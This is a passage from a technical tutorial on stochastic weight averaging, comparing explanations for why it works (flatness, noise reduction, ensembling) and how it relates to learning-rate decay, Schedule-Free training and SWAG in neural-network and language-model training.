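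Moving from the SGD weights towards the SWA weights reduces the SGD network's test error, even though all ten random directions increased it. In a network with a million weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, so there was practically no chance of finding this improvement by trying ten at random.

The group therefore also measured training loss and test error along the straight line through the SGD and SWA solutions, for ResNet-164 and VGG-16. The two measures were lowest at clearly different points on this line. As in the group's plots of planes, the SGD weights were near the steep edge of the flat region, while the SWA weights were well inside it. This resembles the example with the walls. The result also rules out the simplest version of the noise explanation, in which both methods minimize the training loss and SWA gets closer to the minimum.

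#### The trouble with measuring flatness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that most measures of flatness depend on the relative scale of the weights in different layers. Their argument uses the rectifier $\max(0, x)$, then the most common activation function. Multiplying its input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$, so one can multiply the weights of one layer by $\alpha$ and divide those of the next by $\alpha$ without changing any prediction.

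A network with two weights shows the effect on curvature. Let $f(x) = a\max(0, bx)$, and train it on a single example with input 1 and target 1, using the loss $\tfrac12(f-1)^2$. Every pair of positive weights with $ab = 1$ fits perfectly and computes the same function. The Hessian at such a point is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are $a^2 + b^2$ and 0. At $a = b = 1$ the sharpest curvature is 2. At $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ it is about 100, although both networks give the same answer to every input and so generalise equally well.

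Dinh and colleagues proved that a rescaling of this kind can make the largest curvature of any minimum with a non-zero Hessian as large as one likes. Another common measure of flatness is the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low. This volume is infinite for every minimum of such a network in which neither layer's weights are all zero, so it can't rank those minima.

Curvature cannot be lowered without limit. In the two-weight example, it is at least 2 whenever $ab = 1$. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) derives lower bounds on sharpness for networks without activation functions, and these bounds grow in proportion to depth. It also confirms that sharpness can be made arbitrarily large by making one layer's weights small enough.

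This objection weakens a comparison between SWA and SGD less than one between unrelated networks, because both solutions come from the same run, lie in the same basin, and haven't been rescaled. But it still shows that low curvature alone can't be the cause of good predictions. If we rescale every snapshot by the same $\alpha$ and then average, we get the original average with the same rescaling. Its predictions are unchanged, but its measured sharpness may be a hundred times higher. The benefit of averaging these snapshots doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so an explanation of that benefit shouldn't either.

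#### A method that looks for flatness directly

If flat solutions predict better, a method that seeks them directly should do at least as well as SWA. An early attempt was discouraging: Izmailov and colleagues cite a 2017 method called Entropy-SGD, which found wider solutions than SGD but predicted about equally well. Kaddour and colleagues made a more thorough comparison, with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). They measured the largest curvature of the loss on each training batch and took the median over the batches:

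| Task | Ordinary training | SWA | SAM | Averaged SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| Graph network on Code2 | 16.65 | 16.79 | 11.31 | 9.96 |

On CIFAR-100, flatter solutions had larger gains in accuracy, as expected if flatness explains the improvement. SWA increased accuracy by 1.62 percentage points, SAM by 1.82, and averaging the iterates of SAM, which gave the flattest solution, by 2.24.

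Results on Code2, a task in which the network summarises Python code, are evidence against the flatness explanation. SWA left the curvature almost unchanged but raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.7 to 0.8 points on the two graph networks tested. SAM found a flatter solution than SWA but gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Averaging can therefore improve predictions without reducing this measure of sharpness. But SAM's solution is in a different basin, so Dinh and colleagues' objection applies more strongly to comparisons with it.

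The two methods also succeed on different tasks. SWA improved on ordinary training in 10 of 12 graph experiments and SAM in only 4. In ten language experiments, SAM gave the best result seven times and SWA never did. If both worked by finding flat regions, one would expect them to help in roughly the same places. (In this benchmark SWA averaged iterates from the ordinary schedule, without a high constant rate, which may have made it weaker.)

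Averaging the iterates of SAM also usually helped. Kaddour and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, SAM ended close to a steep side of its basin, much as SGD does. A small step in one direction led to twice the loss of an equal step in the opposite direction, while around the SWA solution the loss was about the same on both sides. SAM seems to reach a good basin but not its middle, and averaging then moves the network inwards.

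The argument that SWA predicts better because it lies in the middle of the training basin also fails if the training and test losses have little in common. In one experiment on predicting protein functions, SWA did worse than ordinary training. Along the line between the two solutions, the position of the lowest training loss was almost no guide to the position of the lowest test loss.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

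An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which reliably lowers their NLL. If two networks give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, with a mean of 0.65. The averaged probability is 0.6, which has a loss of 0.51. The loss of the averaged probabilities can never exceed the average loss of the members, because the negative logarithm is convex.

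SWA averages the weights instead, and a Taylor expansion shows why the result can be similar. Let $f(w)$ be one output of the network, such as the probability of "cat" for a given picture. Write snapshot $i$ as $w_i = \bar w + \Delta_i$, so that the deviations $\Delta_i$ add up to zero. Then

$$f(w_i) = f(\bar w) + \nabla f(\bar w)\cdot\Delta_i + \tfrac12\,\Delta_i^\top \nabla^2 f(\bar w)\,\Delta_i + \dots$$

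Averaging over the $T$ snapshots removes the middle term, because $\sum_i \Delta_i = 0$, and leaves

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T} f(w_i) - f(\bar w) \approx \frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Delta_i^\top \nabla^2 f(\bar w)\,\Delta_i$$

The predictions of two snapshots differ in proportion to the size of the deviations, while those of the ensemble and the averaged network differ in proportion to the square of that size.

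For example, let $f(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ and take snapshots at 0.8 and 1.2. Their outputs are 0.690 and 0.769, which differ by 0.079. Averaging the outputs gives 0.7292, and evaluating $f$ at the average weight gives 0.7311, so the two methods differ by only 0.0018. With snapshots at 0.9 and 1.1, the difference between the snapshots' outputs halves to 0.039, and the difference between the two methods falls to a quarter, about 0.0005.

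Izmailov and colleagues checked this on ResNet-164. They used fast geometric ensembling (FGE), a method by Garipov and colleagues that collects networks from one run with a cyclical learning rate and averages their predictions. After 20 epochs, they compared the FGE ensemble with a single network whose weights were the mean of the ensemble's weights. The difference between the two class-probability vectors had an average length of 0.079 over the test images, compared with 0.126 for successive networks in the ensemble. The averaged network and the ensemble chose the same label for 95.26% of the images, while successive networks agreed on at most 87.33%.

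The labels support the ensemble explanation better than the probabilities do. The distance of 0.126 between two members is a generous standard for judging the averaged network, because a typical member is closer to the ensemble than to another member. If the members' deviations were independent and equally large, each member would be about $0.126/\sqrt2 \approx 0.09$ from the average of a large ensemble, which is only a little farther than the averaged network's 0.079. The snapshots in this experiment were evidently too far apart for the second-order difference to be negligible.

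With the same training budget, SWA was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points less accurate than the FGE ensemble on CIFAR-100 and slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10. SWA uses one network for each prediction instead of the 6 to 12 that FGE needs.

Closeness of predictions doesn't by itself prove that SWA keeps the ensemble's advantage, because that advantage is also of second order. To see how the two compare, take a single weight whose snapshots have variance $V$. Let $\ell(f)$ be the loss on one example as a function of the network's output before it becomes a probability. Expanding the loss around the mean weight gives

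$$\text{mean loss of the snapshots} - \text{loss of the averaged network} \approx \tfrac12 V\left(\ell''\, (f')^2 + \ell'\, f''\right)$$

The bracket is the curvature of the loss with respect to the weight, so the whole expression is the gain from cancelling noise. Its first term is the gain an ensemble gets from averaging outputs. The second is the effect of averaging weights instead of outputs, and it is proportional to $\ell'$, the slope of the loss with respect to the output. When the network already fits an example well, $\ell'$ is close to zero, so cancelling noise and ensembling give nearly the same gain. The two gains can differ on test images that the network gets wrong, where $\ell'$ is larger.

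### Telling the explanations apart

Guo, Jin and Liu tested the noise and flatness explanations in the 2023 journal version of *Stochastic Weight Averaging Revisited*. They trained three image networks without momentum or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and recorded the accuracy of the individual snapshots and of their average.

When ordinary training had converged before SWA began, the high or cyclical learning rate and the averaging both had little effect. With PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.24% before SWA and 89.17% after. When ordinary training stopped after only 30 epochs, the new learning-rate schedule produced better snapshots, and averaging improved on those again. On ImageNet, the individual snapshots were already better than the pretrained networks they started from, and averaging brought a further improvement for three of the four network designs. So part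 of the gain that Izmailov and colleagues found on ImageNet probably came from the additional training.

The one-weight formula helps to explain why averaging gives no gain after convergence. Guo, Jin and Liu found that without momentum, SGD could settle in a deep valley where the gradient was close to zero for every batch. There $s^2$ is close to zero, so the snapshots are almost identical and averaging has nothing to cancel. However, the flatness and ensembling explanations also predict no gain, since a network that has stopped moving neither circles a region nor produces varied predictions. The result shows that SWA needs variation between snapshots, but not how SWA uses that variation.

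They credit variance reduction because the average was always more accurate than the worst snapshot. This is weak evidence, since a randomly chosen snapshot would normally be more accurate than the worst one too. The cases where SWA did worse are more informative. On a text task that asks whether two sentences mean the same, SWA reached 87.50% and SGD 87.98%. On MUTAG, a set of molecules, replacing the last 30 of 300 epochs with SWA reduced accuracy from 89% to 84%, though MUTAG has only 188 molecules, so the difference is at most nine molecules. Applying SWA two or three times in a row found flatter solutions than applying it once, but only if the preceding training had not converged.

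*Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) uses symmetry as a sharper test. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when turned by 90 degrees. Training a network on rotated copies, a form of data augmentation, teaches it this symmetry only approximately.

They model the end of training as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a steady pull draws the weights towards a minimum while random noise of constant strength pushes them away. This extends the one-weight calculation to continuous time and to all the weights at once. They measure the benefit of averaging by the ratio $R$ of the last iterate's expected loss to that of the average. If the snapshots are far enough apart to be independent, $R$ grows in proportion to the number of snapshots.

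For an average over every step, they use the fact that a classifier's gradient-noise covariance is roughly equal to its Hessian near a minimum that fits the data well. Noise is then strongest in the sharpest directions. Setting $s^2 = \lambda$ in the formulas above gives an expected loss of about $\eta\lambda/4$ for a single iterate and $1/(2n)$ for the mean of $n$. Adding up the directions gives

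$$R \approx \frac{\eta n}{2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{m}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures and $m$ is the number of directions with curvature well above $1/(\eta n)$. In much flatter directions, averaging changes almost nothing.

The ratio grows without limit because the model includes only the loss above the minimum. Real test losses also include errors that averaging cannot remove. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the loss fell from 0.407 to 0.220, a ratio of 1.85. The loss rose in 2 of 12 image experiments.

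The model's prediction about symmetry matched experiments much better. Noise pushes the weights away from settings that treat all rotations alike. When every rotation is equally common in the training data, each push is as likely as its rotated counterparts, so the pushes cancel in the average. Huang and colleagues measured how often a network gives the four rotated copies of an image the same label. SWA increased this consistency in all 12 image experiments. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, consistency rose from 87.9% to 96.1% and accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.9%. For a graph-based image network on ImageNet-100, consistency rose from 91.1% to 93.0%, although accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

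The pattern was the same for molecules. In nine experiments across three datasets and three groups of three-dimensional rotations, consistency rose every time. Accuracy fell in five experiments and rose in four, but in seven of the nine the change was smaller than the variation between runs.

The gain in symmetry distinguishes between the explanations better than accuracy does. Noise reduction predicts this gain, and so does ensembling, since earlier work had proved that very large ensembles trained on augmented data become exactly symmetric. Flatness gives no reason to expect it. The gain also appears where accuracy doesn't improve, so averaging can cancel noise as predicted without raising accuracy.

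Huang and colleagues also proved that, for wide networks and long averages, the loss due to broken symmetry should fall faster than the total loss. For four rotations, the theorem guarantees an advantage of at most 4/3. Two simple fully connected networks, which came closest to meeting the theorem's assumptions, had advantages of 1.14 and 1.44, and the other networks had advantages between 1.5 and 5.1. The theory assumes that the weights stay near one minimum and the noise keeps the same strength, so we can conclude little from it about networks that are still moving between regions.

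The evidence favours noise reduction as the main cause of the improvement, and suggests that ensembling is largely the same effect seen in the predictions. In image networks, the improvement often comes with flatness, but the Code2 results show that flatness isn't necessary.

Noise reduction on a parabola can't explain why SWA had a slightly higher training loss than ordinary SGD in 2018 but a lower test error. A shifted, lopsided basin would explain it, as Izmailov and colleagues argue, but so might the learning rate. Ordinary SGD finishes at a low rate, which lets it fit the peculiarities of the training set more closely, and SWA skips that stage. Their line plots are consistent with both explanations because the two networks being compared differ in both averaging and learning rate.

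## When to average and when to lower the learning rate

Averaging and a falling learning rate both reduce the noise that SGD leaves in the weights, so a practitioner has to choose one or decide how to combine them. The choice matters most in pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training a language model on general text, because most schedules that lower the learning rate require choosing the run's length in advance.

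### Averaging as a decay applied afterwards

Start from weights $w_0$ and let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be the next three updates, all made at a constant learning rate. The next three snapshots are $w_0+u_1$, $w_0+u_1+u_2$ and $w_0+u_1+u_2+u_3$, and their equal mean is

$$w_0 + u_1 + \tfrac23 u_2 + \tfrac13 u_3$$

The average includes the first update in full because all three snapshots contain it, but only a third of the last update, which is in just one snapshot. A learning rate that fell linearly over the three steps would scale the updates by the same factors, so averaging the snapshots amounts to applying a linear decay after training.

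Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, proved a general version for any learning rate that never rises. Suppose we want to keep a share $r_i$ of update $i$, with $1 \ge r_1 \ge \dots \ge r_k \ge 0$. Then

$$w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i u_i = \sum_{j=0}^{k} c_j w_j, \qquad c_0 = 1 - r_1, \quad c_j = r_j - r_{j+1}, \quad c_k = r_k$$

This follows because update $i$ is part of snapshots $i$ to $k$, so its share of the average is $c_i + \dots + c_k$. Subtracting the share of update $i+1$ gives the weight $c_i$ of snapshot $i$.

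The formula shows which decay each kind of average imitates. A popular decay, called 1-sqrt, lowers the learning rate quickly at first and then more slowly. Over four updates, it scales the updates by 1, 0.50, 0.29 and 0.13, so the matching snapshot weights, from oldest to newest, are 0.50, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, uses "1-sqrt" differently, for an average of the last six snapshots that gives more weight to newer ones. By the theorem, that average imitates a rate that stays high for longer and then drops steeply.

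The theorem only reweights updates that training has already made at the full learning rate, so *QAM* (2026), a later paper on averaging, describes it as an exact result about recorded updates. If the learning rate had actually been lowered, SGD would have reached different weights after the first reduced step, which would have changed every later gradient.

The one-weight parabola shows how much this can matter. The example uses a learning rate of 0.1, gradient noise of variance 1, and 1,000 more training steps. The table gives the noise left in a sharp direction (curvature 1) and the share of the initial distance to the minimum left in a flat one (curvature 0.01).

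| Final weights | Variance, sharp direction | Distance left, flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Last iterate, constant rate | 0.053 | 37% |
| Equal mean of all 1,000 iterates | 0.001 | 63% |
| Last iterate, linear decay to zero | 0.004 | 61% |

Averaging the weights and lowering the learning rate both remove most of the noise, and they sacrifice a similar amount of progress in the flat direction. When the loss is a parabola, averaging leaves less noise than lowering the learning rate does.

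Real loss surfaces bend, which counts against averaging. Song, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Through the River*, picture the loss of a language model as a winding river between steep hills. Training makes lasting progress along the river, while noise throws the weights up the hillsides. Their toy example has two weights and the loss

$$\tfrac12(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2 + \log(1 + e^{-w_1})$$

The river is the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, along which the loss falls slowly as $w_1$ grows. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(2, \tfrac12)$ are both on the curve, where the first term of the loss is 0. Their mean is slightly off it, and the term there is 0.008. For $(1, 1)$ and $(4, \tfrac14)$, the term at the mean is 0.16. Averaging over a long stretch of the river therefore puts the weights off the curve, whereas training with a decaying learning rate can follow the bend because it keeps correcting the weights as they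 move.

### Four ways to average

SWA's running mean needs one extra copy of the model's weights. It suits a final training phase of known length at a constant learning rate. It is a poor choice for tracking a run that is still improving quickly, because it counts early snapshots as much as recent ones.

An *exponential moving average* (EMA) forgets gradually:

$$\bar w_t = \beta\,\bar w_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,w_t$$

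An exponential moving average also needs one extra copy of the weights. With $\beta = 0.999$, an old iterate's contribution halves about every 690 steps. This method suits runs that need an up-to-date average at any moment without stored snapshots. But a fixed $\beta$ means a fixed window, and the best window usually grows as the run gets longer. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a solution by Meterez and colleagues, who set $\beta_t = 2^{-f/t}$ at step $t$, which gives a half-life of $t/f$ steps. With $f = 100$, the half-life is always 1% of the run so far, similar to the window of about 1% that worked best for Ajroldi and colleagues.

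The *SwaFlow* experiments applied this rule to a 3-billion-weight model trained without any decay. The model's prediction loss on held-out text fell from 1.006 to 0.968. The team computed the average after training, from snapshots taken every 20 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so this kind of average doesn't have to be computed during training.

A *sliding window*, often called latest weight averaging or LAWA, gives equal weight to the last $K$ snapshots, taken $s$ steps apart:

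$$\bar w_t = \frac1K \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} w_{t-js}$$

Each new snapshot changes the mean by the difference between it and the oldest snapshot, divided by $K$. The method stores $K$ copies of the model so that the oldest is still available. Song and colleagues put one copy of a model with 8 billion weights at just over 16 gigabytes, so a window of eight takes about 130 gigabytes, which is a lot of GPU memory but little disk space.

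At a constant learning rate, weighting the snapshots in the window equally seems to work better than exponential weighting. *Extra-Merge* (2026) found that equal weighting gave the lowest and steadiest validation loss in language-model pretraining. More elaborate methods are not obviously better. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), the best version of TIES, a method for merging separately fine-tuned models, did worse than keeping the last snapshot.

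*Schedule-Free* training, which Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, differs from the other three because the average affects the training. It uses three sets of weights: the optimizer updates $z$, $x$ is the running average, and $y$ is where the gradient is measured.

Each training step makes three changes in turn, where an arrow means that the value on the right replaces the one on the left:

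$$y \leftarrow z + \beta\,(x - z), \qquad z \leftarrow z - \gamma\,G(y), \qquad x \leftarrow x + c\,(z - x)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the step direction of an ordinary optimiser. After the start of training, $c$ is close to one divided by the number of values in the average, including the new one. Suppose one weight has $z = 2$ and $x = 1$, where $x$ is the mean of nine values. With $\beta = 0.9$, the optimiser measures the gradient at 1.1, close to the average. If the resulting step is −0.5, $z$ moves to 1.5 and $x$ only to 1.05. The finished model uses the average, $x$.

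Defazio (2026) reports in *ScheduleFree+* that averaging a neural network's whole run converges very poorly without the feedback Schedule-Free uses. Schedule-Free also needs no more memory than AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. AdamW stores two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. The original version of Schedule-Free drops the average of the gradients and uses the space for a second set of weights. Schedule-Free suits long or open-ended runs, but it can't be added to a finished run because it replaces the optimiser.

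### Can averaging replace the decay?

Ajroldi and colleagues found that averaging could save time but not replace learning rate decay. On their seven tasks, averaged weights reached the target scores in about 78% of the steps that the underlying optimiser needed. They estimated that averaging would cut the time for the whole set of tasks from 636 GPU-hours to between 540 and 548. But even with heavily tuned averaging, a constant learning rate gave worse final scores than a decaying one on every task except medical image reconstruction, where results varied a lot between runs.

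Tian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a much larger model, which had 16.3 billion weights and used 1.4 billion of them for each token. They trained it at a constant learning rate on 10.2 trillion tokens, then continued in two ways on another 400 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One branch lowered the learning rate, and the other kept it constant and averaged snapshots taken every 25 billion tokens.

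| Final model | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 1-sqrt decay | 62.67 |
| Constant rate, exponential average | 63.01 |
| Constant rate, equal average | 63.95 |
| Constant rate, 1-sqrt average | 64.06 |

The equal average still beat the decay by 1.2 points after both models were fine-tuned on the same instructions. The length of the window mattered more than the number of snapshots in it. Within a window of 80 billion tokens, the last snapshot alone scored 60.33, an average of two scored 62.77, and an average of eight scored 63.78. Averaging sixteen did no better than averaging eight.

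Part of this gain may be luck. Tian and colleagues reported the best-scoring model from each branch and tried several windows for the averages, which gave the averaging branch more chances at a high score. The averaged model was also slightly worse at predicting text, with a language-modelling loss of 0.697 against 0.675.

NVIDIA's tests in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) help reconcile the two results. On a model with 30 billion weights, averaging over about 500 billion tokens beat a real decay of that length, as Tian and colleagues had found, but averaging over 1 trillion or 1.5 trillion tokens did not. The decay in Tian and colleagues' experiment covered only the last 4% of the run, whereas Ajroldi and colleagues compared averaging with a rate that fell throughout training. So averaging can replace a short final decay, but not one that covers much of the run. A bending valley would explain this,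 because snapshots from a longer stretch of training span more of the bend.

Averaging is more clearly useful for judging a model partway through a run. While the learning rate is constant, a single snapshot scores well below what the model could reach after a decay. Developers traditionally measure that potential by branching off a separate decay run, which takes a lot of computation. Tian and colleagues ran such decays from five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens, and the average of four recent snapshots scored close to the decayed model each time. For the main 120-billion-weight Nemotron model, the best of three averages scored 2 to 4 points above the current snapshot throughout the constant phase. NVIDIA estimated that averaging could save about 4 trillion tokens of decay runs, or 16% of the computation for pretraining.

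Scores taken right after pretraining can also be misleading if the model will be fine-tuned later. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared learning rate schedules for models with 1 and 8 billion weights. Models trained without decay could score poorly after pretraining but still score best after fine-tuning. A comparison between averaging and decay should therefore include any further training planned for the model.

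### How well Schedule-Free training works

Song and colleagues tested whether Schedule-Free training leaves any noise for other methods to remove. They trained a language model with 124 million weights on about 6 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. At intervals, they separately tried decaying the learning rate and taking an exponential average of the weights. Both methods lowered the loss with ordinary AdamW, but neither did with well-tuned Schedule-Free training.

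The good result came with $\beta = 0.95$, and this tuning was essential. At 0.1 or 0.5, a short decay produced a sharp drop in the loss, so the averaged weights had not been following the river. In a run from earlier work, the loss rose towards the end of training even at 0.9, although that run also used a different setting for the average of squared gradients.

The original method also handled large batches poorly. In Defazio's tests, it broke down at 2 million tokens per batch, while AdamW kept working until 4 million. ScheduleFree+ fixes this by restoring the average of the gradients, which requires storing one more number per weight. It also delays averaging until after the early steps and sets the learning rate automatically from the loss and the size of the gradient. For long runs, it raises $\beta$ gradually from 0.8 to 0.965 and gives later iterates more weight in the average.

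The results depend strongly on the length of the run:

- At 1,000 tokens per weight, ScheduleFree+ beat a tuned linear decay for models with 120 million to 1 billion weights. For the smallest, the linear decay needed a 45% longer run to reach the same loss, so ScheduleFree+ saved 31% of the training time.
- At 100 tokens per weight, it beat the linear decay at every size except the largest, 2 billion weights.
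- At 20 tokens per weight, it was ahead for small models and slightly behind for larger ones.

ScheduleFree+ also beat a constant learning rate with a short final decay at both 20 and 100 tokens per weight. In Defazio's experiments, a linear decay over the whole run consistently did better than the short decay when the run length was known, but the short decay is the realistic alternative for developers who don't know the length. Raising $\beta$ over time requires choosing how long the increase should take, which brings back some of the planning that the method was meant to avoid, though Defazio reports that long runs with a fixed $\beta$ still beat the schedules.

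### What averaging adds after a full decay

Once the learning rate has fallen close to zero, averaging usually improves a language model little or not at all. As the noise explanation predicts, the last snapshots are by then nearly identical, and older ones are noisier and less trained.

*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest numbers, from a model with 2 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Averaging snapshots from the decayed run changed the mean benchmark score from 55.99 to 55.57 when the training text was in random order, and from 57.17 to 57.18 when the better text came last. Tian and colleagues also found no gain from averaging within a decay. In the Nemotron run, the averaged and unaveraged models scored about the same by the end of a decay over 5 trillion tokens, although NVIDIA chose an average as the final base model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation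 Model for German and English* (2026) reports that none of the several averages tried after the decay was consistently better.

Image generation is an exception. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) studied diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. It decayed the learning rate from five points in one run, each time to 1% of its starting value. An exponential average improved the result in all five cases. In one, the FID score, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, fell from 9.49 to 9.12. Averaging may have helped more here because the rate did not reach zero. With averaging, decaying the rate gave better results than keeping it constant in four of the five cases and slightly worse results in the other, so the two methods removed partly different errors.

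#### Stopping the decay early

If a full decay leaves no noise for averaging to remove, one can decay less and use averaging to remove the remaining noise. Luo and colleagues went back to a snapshot with about 2% of the run left, held the learning rate at its value there, and averaged six late snapshots. Averaging raised the score from 57.12 to 57.81, 0.64 points above the fully decayed model. A second attempt stopped the decay earlier and gained more from averaging, but reached only 56.80. The choice of when to stop decaying therefore mattered more than the averaging.

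Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, studied this combination in more detail. Their method moves only part of the way from the last iterate $w_T$ to the sliding-window mean $\bar w_T$:

$$\hat w = (1-\alpha)\,w_T + \alpha\,\bar w_T$$

A larger $\alpha$ removes more noise but gives up more of the recent progress. When the loss is a parabola, the expected loss is a quadratic function of $\alpha$, so the best $\alpha$ can lie strictly between 0 and 1.

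A single step shows why averaging favours a higher learning rate. Let a step of size $\eta$ along $-g$ take the weights from $w$ to $w - \eta g$. Applying the formula to these two points gives

$$\hat w = w - \left(1 - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right)\eta\, g$$

Averaging effectively shortens the model's step, so $\eta$ must be larger by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha/2)$ for the step to be as long as the best one without averaging. For a full average ($\alpha = 1$), this factor is 2.

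Ousherovitch and Wang tested this on a language model with 286 million weights. They stopped the learning rate's decay at 5%, 10% or 15% of its peak and averaged eight snapshots from the last 7.5% of training. The table shows the change in validation loss relative to the last iterate of the 5% run, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, so negative numbers are better.

| Lowest learning rate | Last iterate | Partial average, $\alpha = 0.55$ |
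|---|---|---|
| 5% of peak | 0 | −0.71 |
| 10% of peak | +0.92 | −1.20 |
| 15% of peak | +3.76 | −1.56 |

Stopping the decay earlier made the last iterate worse but the averaged model better. The best $\alpha$ rose from 0.40 when the decay stopped at 5% to 0.70 when it stopped at 15%. At 5%, a full average was worse than no averaging by 0.73 thousandths, but at a constant learning rate, Tian and colleagues' equal averages scored well above the last snapshot. Full averaging is riskier during a decay because the older snapshots are noisier and less trained.

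The gains are small. On a larger model, the combination lowered the loss by about 0.1%, from 0.7202 to 0.7196 bits per byte, and it did so in all three repetitions. The smaller model was trained on only about 98 million tokens, a third of a token per weight, so it was still learning quickly when training ended. Old snapshots therefore make the average unusually bad, and full averaging would probably do less harm in a longer run.

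#### Averaging several branches

Averaging within one run can't remove an error that all its snapshots share. *Trajectory Soup* therefore starts several branches from the same snapshot, with different data orders, learning rates or other settings, and averages the best snapshots from each. In its model of the loss near a minimum, with $N$ branches,

$$\text{excess loss} = \text{bias} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{N K_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{N}$$

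$V_{\text{within}}$ is the loss due to noise along one branch, $V_{\text{between}}$ is the loss due to lasting differences between branches, and $K_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of effectively independent snapshots per branch. More snapshots reduce only the middle term, while more branches reduce both the middle and last terms.

The main experiment used a model with 7.9 billion weights, 1.3 billion of them active for each token, in a late stage of training on specialised text. The best average from one run scored 68.55. Splitting the same number of tokens among branches gave 68.72, and training every branch for the full 600 billion tokens gave 68.96. In a further comparison, averaging six snapshots from each of two branches beat averaging twelve from one, so the gain did not come from having more snapshots.

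A gain of 0.17 points at equal computation is small, and the comparison excludes the computation used to search for the best snapshots and number of branches. A smaller model with 2 billion weights, trained with a final decay, gained only 0.09 points at equal computation and 0.52 with more. Branches are therefore worth considering mainly when extending a single run has stopped helping and more computation is still available.

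### Choosing

If the length of training is unknown, a good approach is to keep the learning rate constant and average during training, with a window of about 1% of the run so far. Saving the latest full training state as well, including the optimiser's, lets you run a decay from it when training is close to ending. For very long runs of small and medium-sized language models, ScheduleFree+ has the best evidence, but $\beta$ needs to be set carefully.

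If you know how long the run will be and care only about the final model, it makes sense to lower the learning rate over most of the run. You can then use held-out data to compare the last iterate with an average of the iterates from the final few per cent of the run. If the average does better, a later run can stop lowering the rate at 10% or 15% of its peak.

Averaging makes sense when a project needs usable models during the run, even if a learning-rate decay will follow. Averaging a sliding window of four to twelve snapshots gives a good estimate of what a short decay would achieve, and it takes almost no computation.

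Averaging is still possible when GPU memory is tight. A training run can save snapshots to disk for averaging afterward, and the original Schedule-Free method needs no more memory than AdamW. Ordinary learning rate decay needs no extra copy of the weights, so it also works when disk space is short.

If the learning rate has already decayed, averaging the last few snapshots is worth trying because it takes only minutes, but the last iterate should remain the default unless the average is clearly better on held-out data. For a larger gain, one can return to a snapshot from before the rate became very small, continue training at a constant rate, and average the snapshots from that run. With diffusion models, one should keep the exponential average in any case.

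## How to fit a Gaussian to the snapshots and sample from it

SWA keeps only the mean of the snapshots. SWAG also uses the differences between them to fit a Gaussian centred on that mean. Training is unchanged, except that SWAG records a few extra quantities at each snapshot. How well the Gaussian approximates the posterior depends on the learning rate and the noise in the gradients.

### Recording the spread

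SWAG begins where SWA does, after ordinary training and usually at a constant learning rate. At the $n$-th snapshot, $w_n$, it takes four steps:

1. Update the running mean $\bar w_n$, as in SWA.
2. Update a running mean of the squared weights, $\overline{w^2}$, in the same way.
3. Subtract the new running mean from the snapshot and store the difference, $D_n = w_n - \bar w_n$, as a column of the deviation matrix $D$.
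4. If $D$ now has more than $K$ columns, delete the oldest.

After the last snapshot, the variance of each weight is the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean. These variances form a diagonal matrix:

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \operatorname{diag}\left(\overline{w^2} - \bar w^2\right)$$

The $K$ stored deviations give a second estimate, which includes the covariances between weights:

$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\,D D^\top$$

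Maddox and colleagues take half the sum of the two matrices as the covariance of the Gaussian:

$$\mathcal N\left(\bar w,\ \tfrac12\left(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\right)\right)$$

The factor ½ is needed because both matrices contain the variance of every weight, so their sum counts it twice. But the covariances between different weights appear only in the low-rank part, so halving the sum halves them too. SWAG therefore gets the variances roughly right but understates the correlations between weights.

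### An example with two weights

Take a network with two weights and three snapshots, (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4).

| Snapshot | Running mean | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (3, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 4) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |

The mean is (2, 2) and the mean of the squares is (4.667, 6.667), so the diagonal variances are 0.667 and 2.667. With $K = 2$, only the last two deviations remain, and $K - 1 = 1$, so

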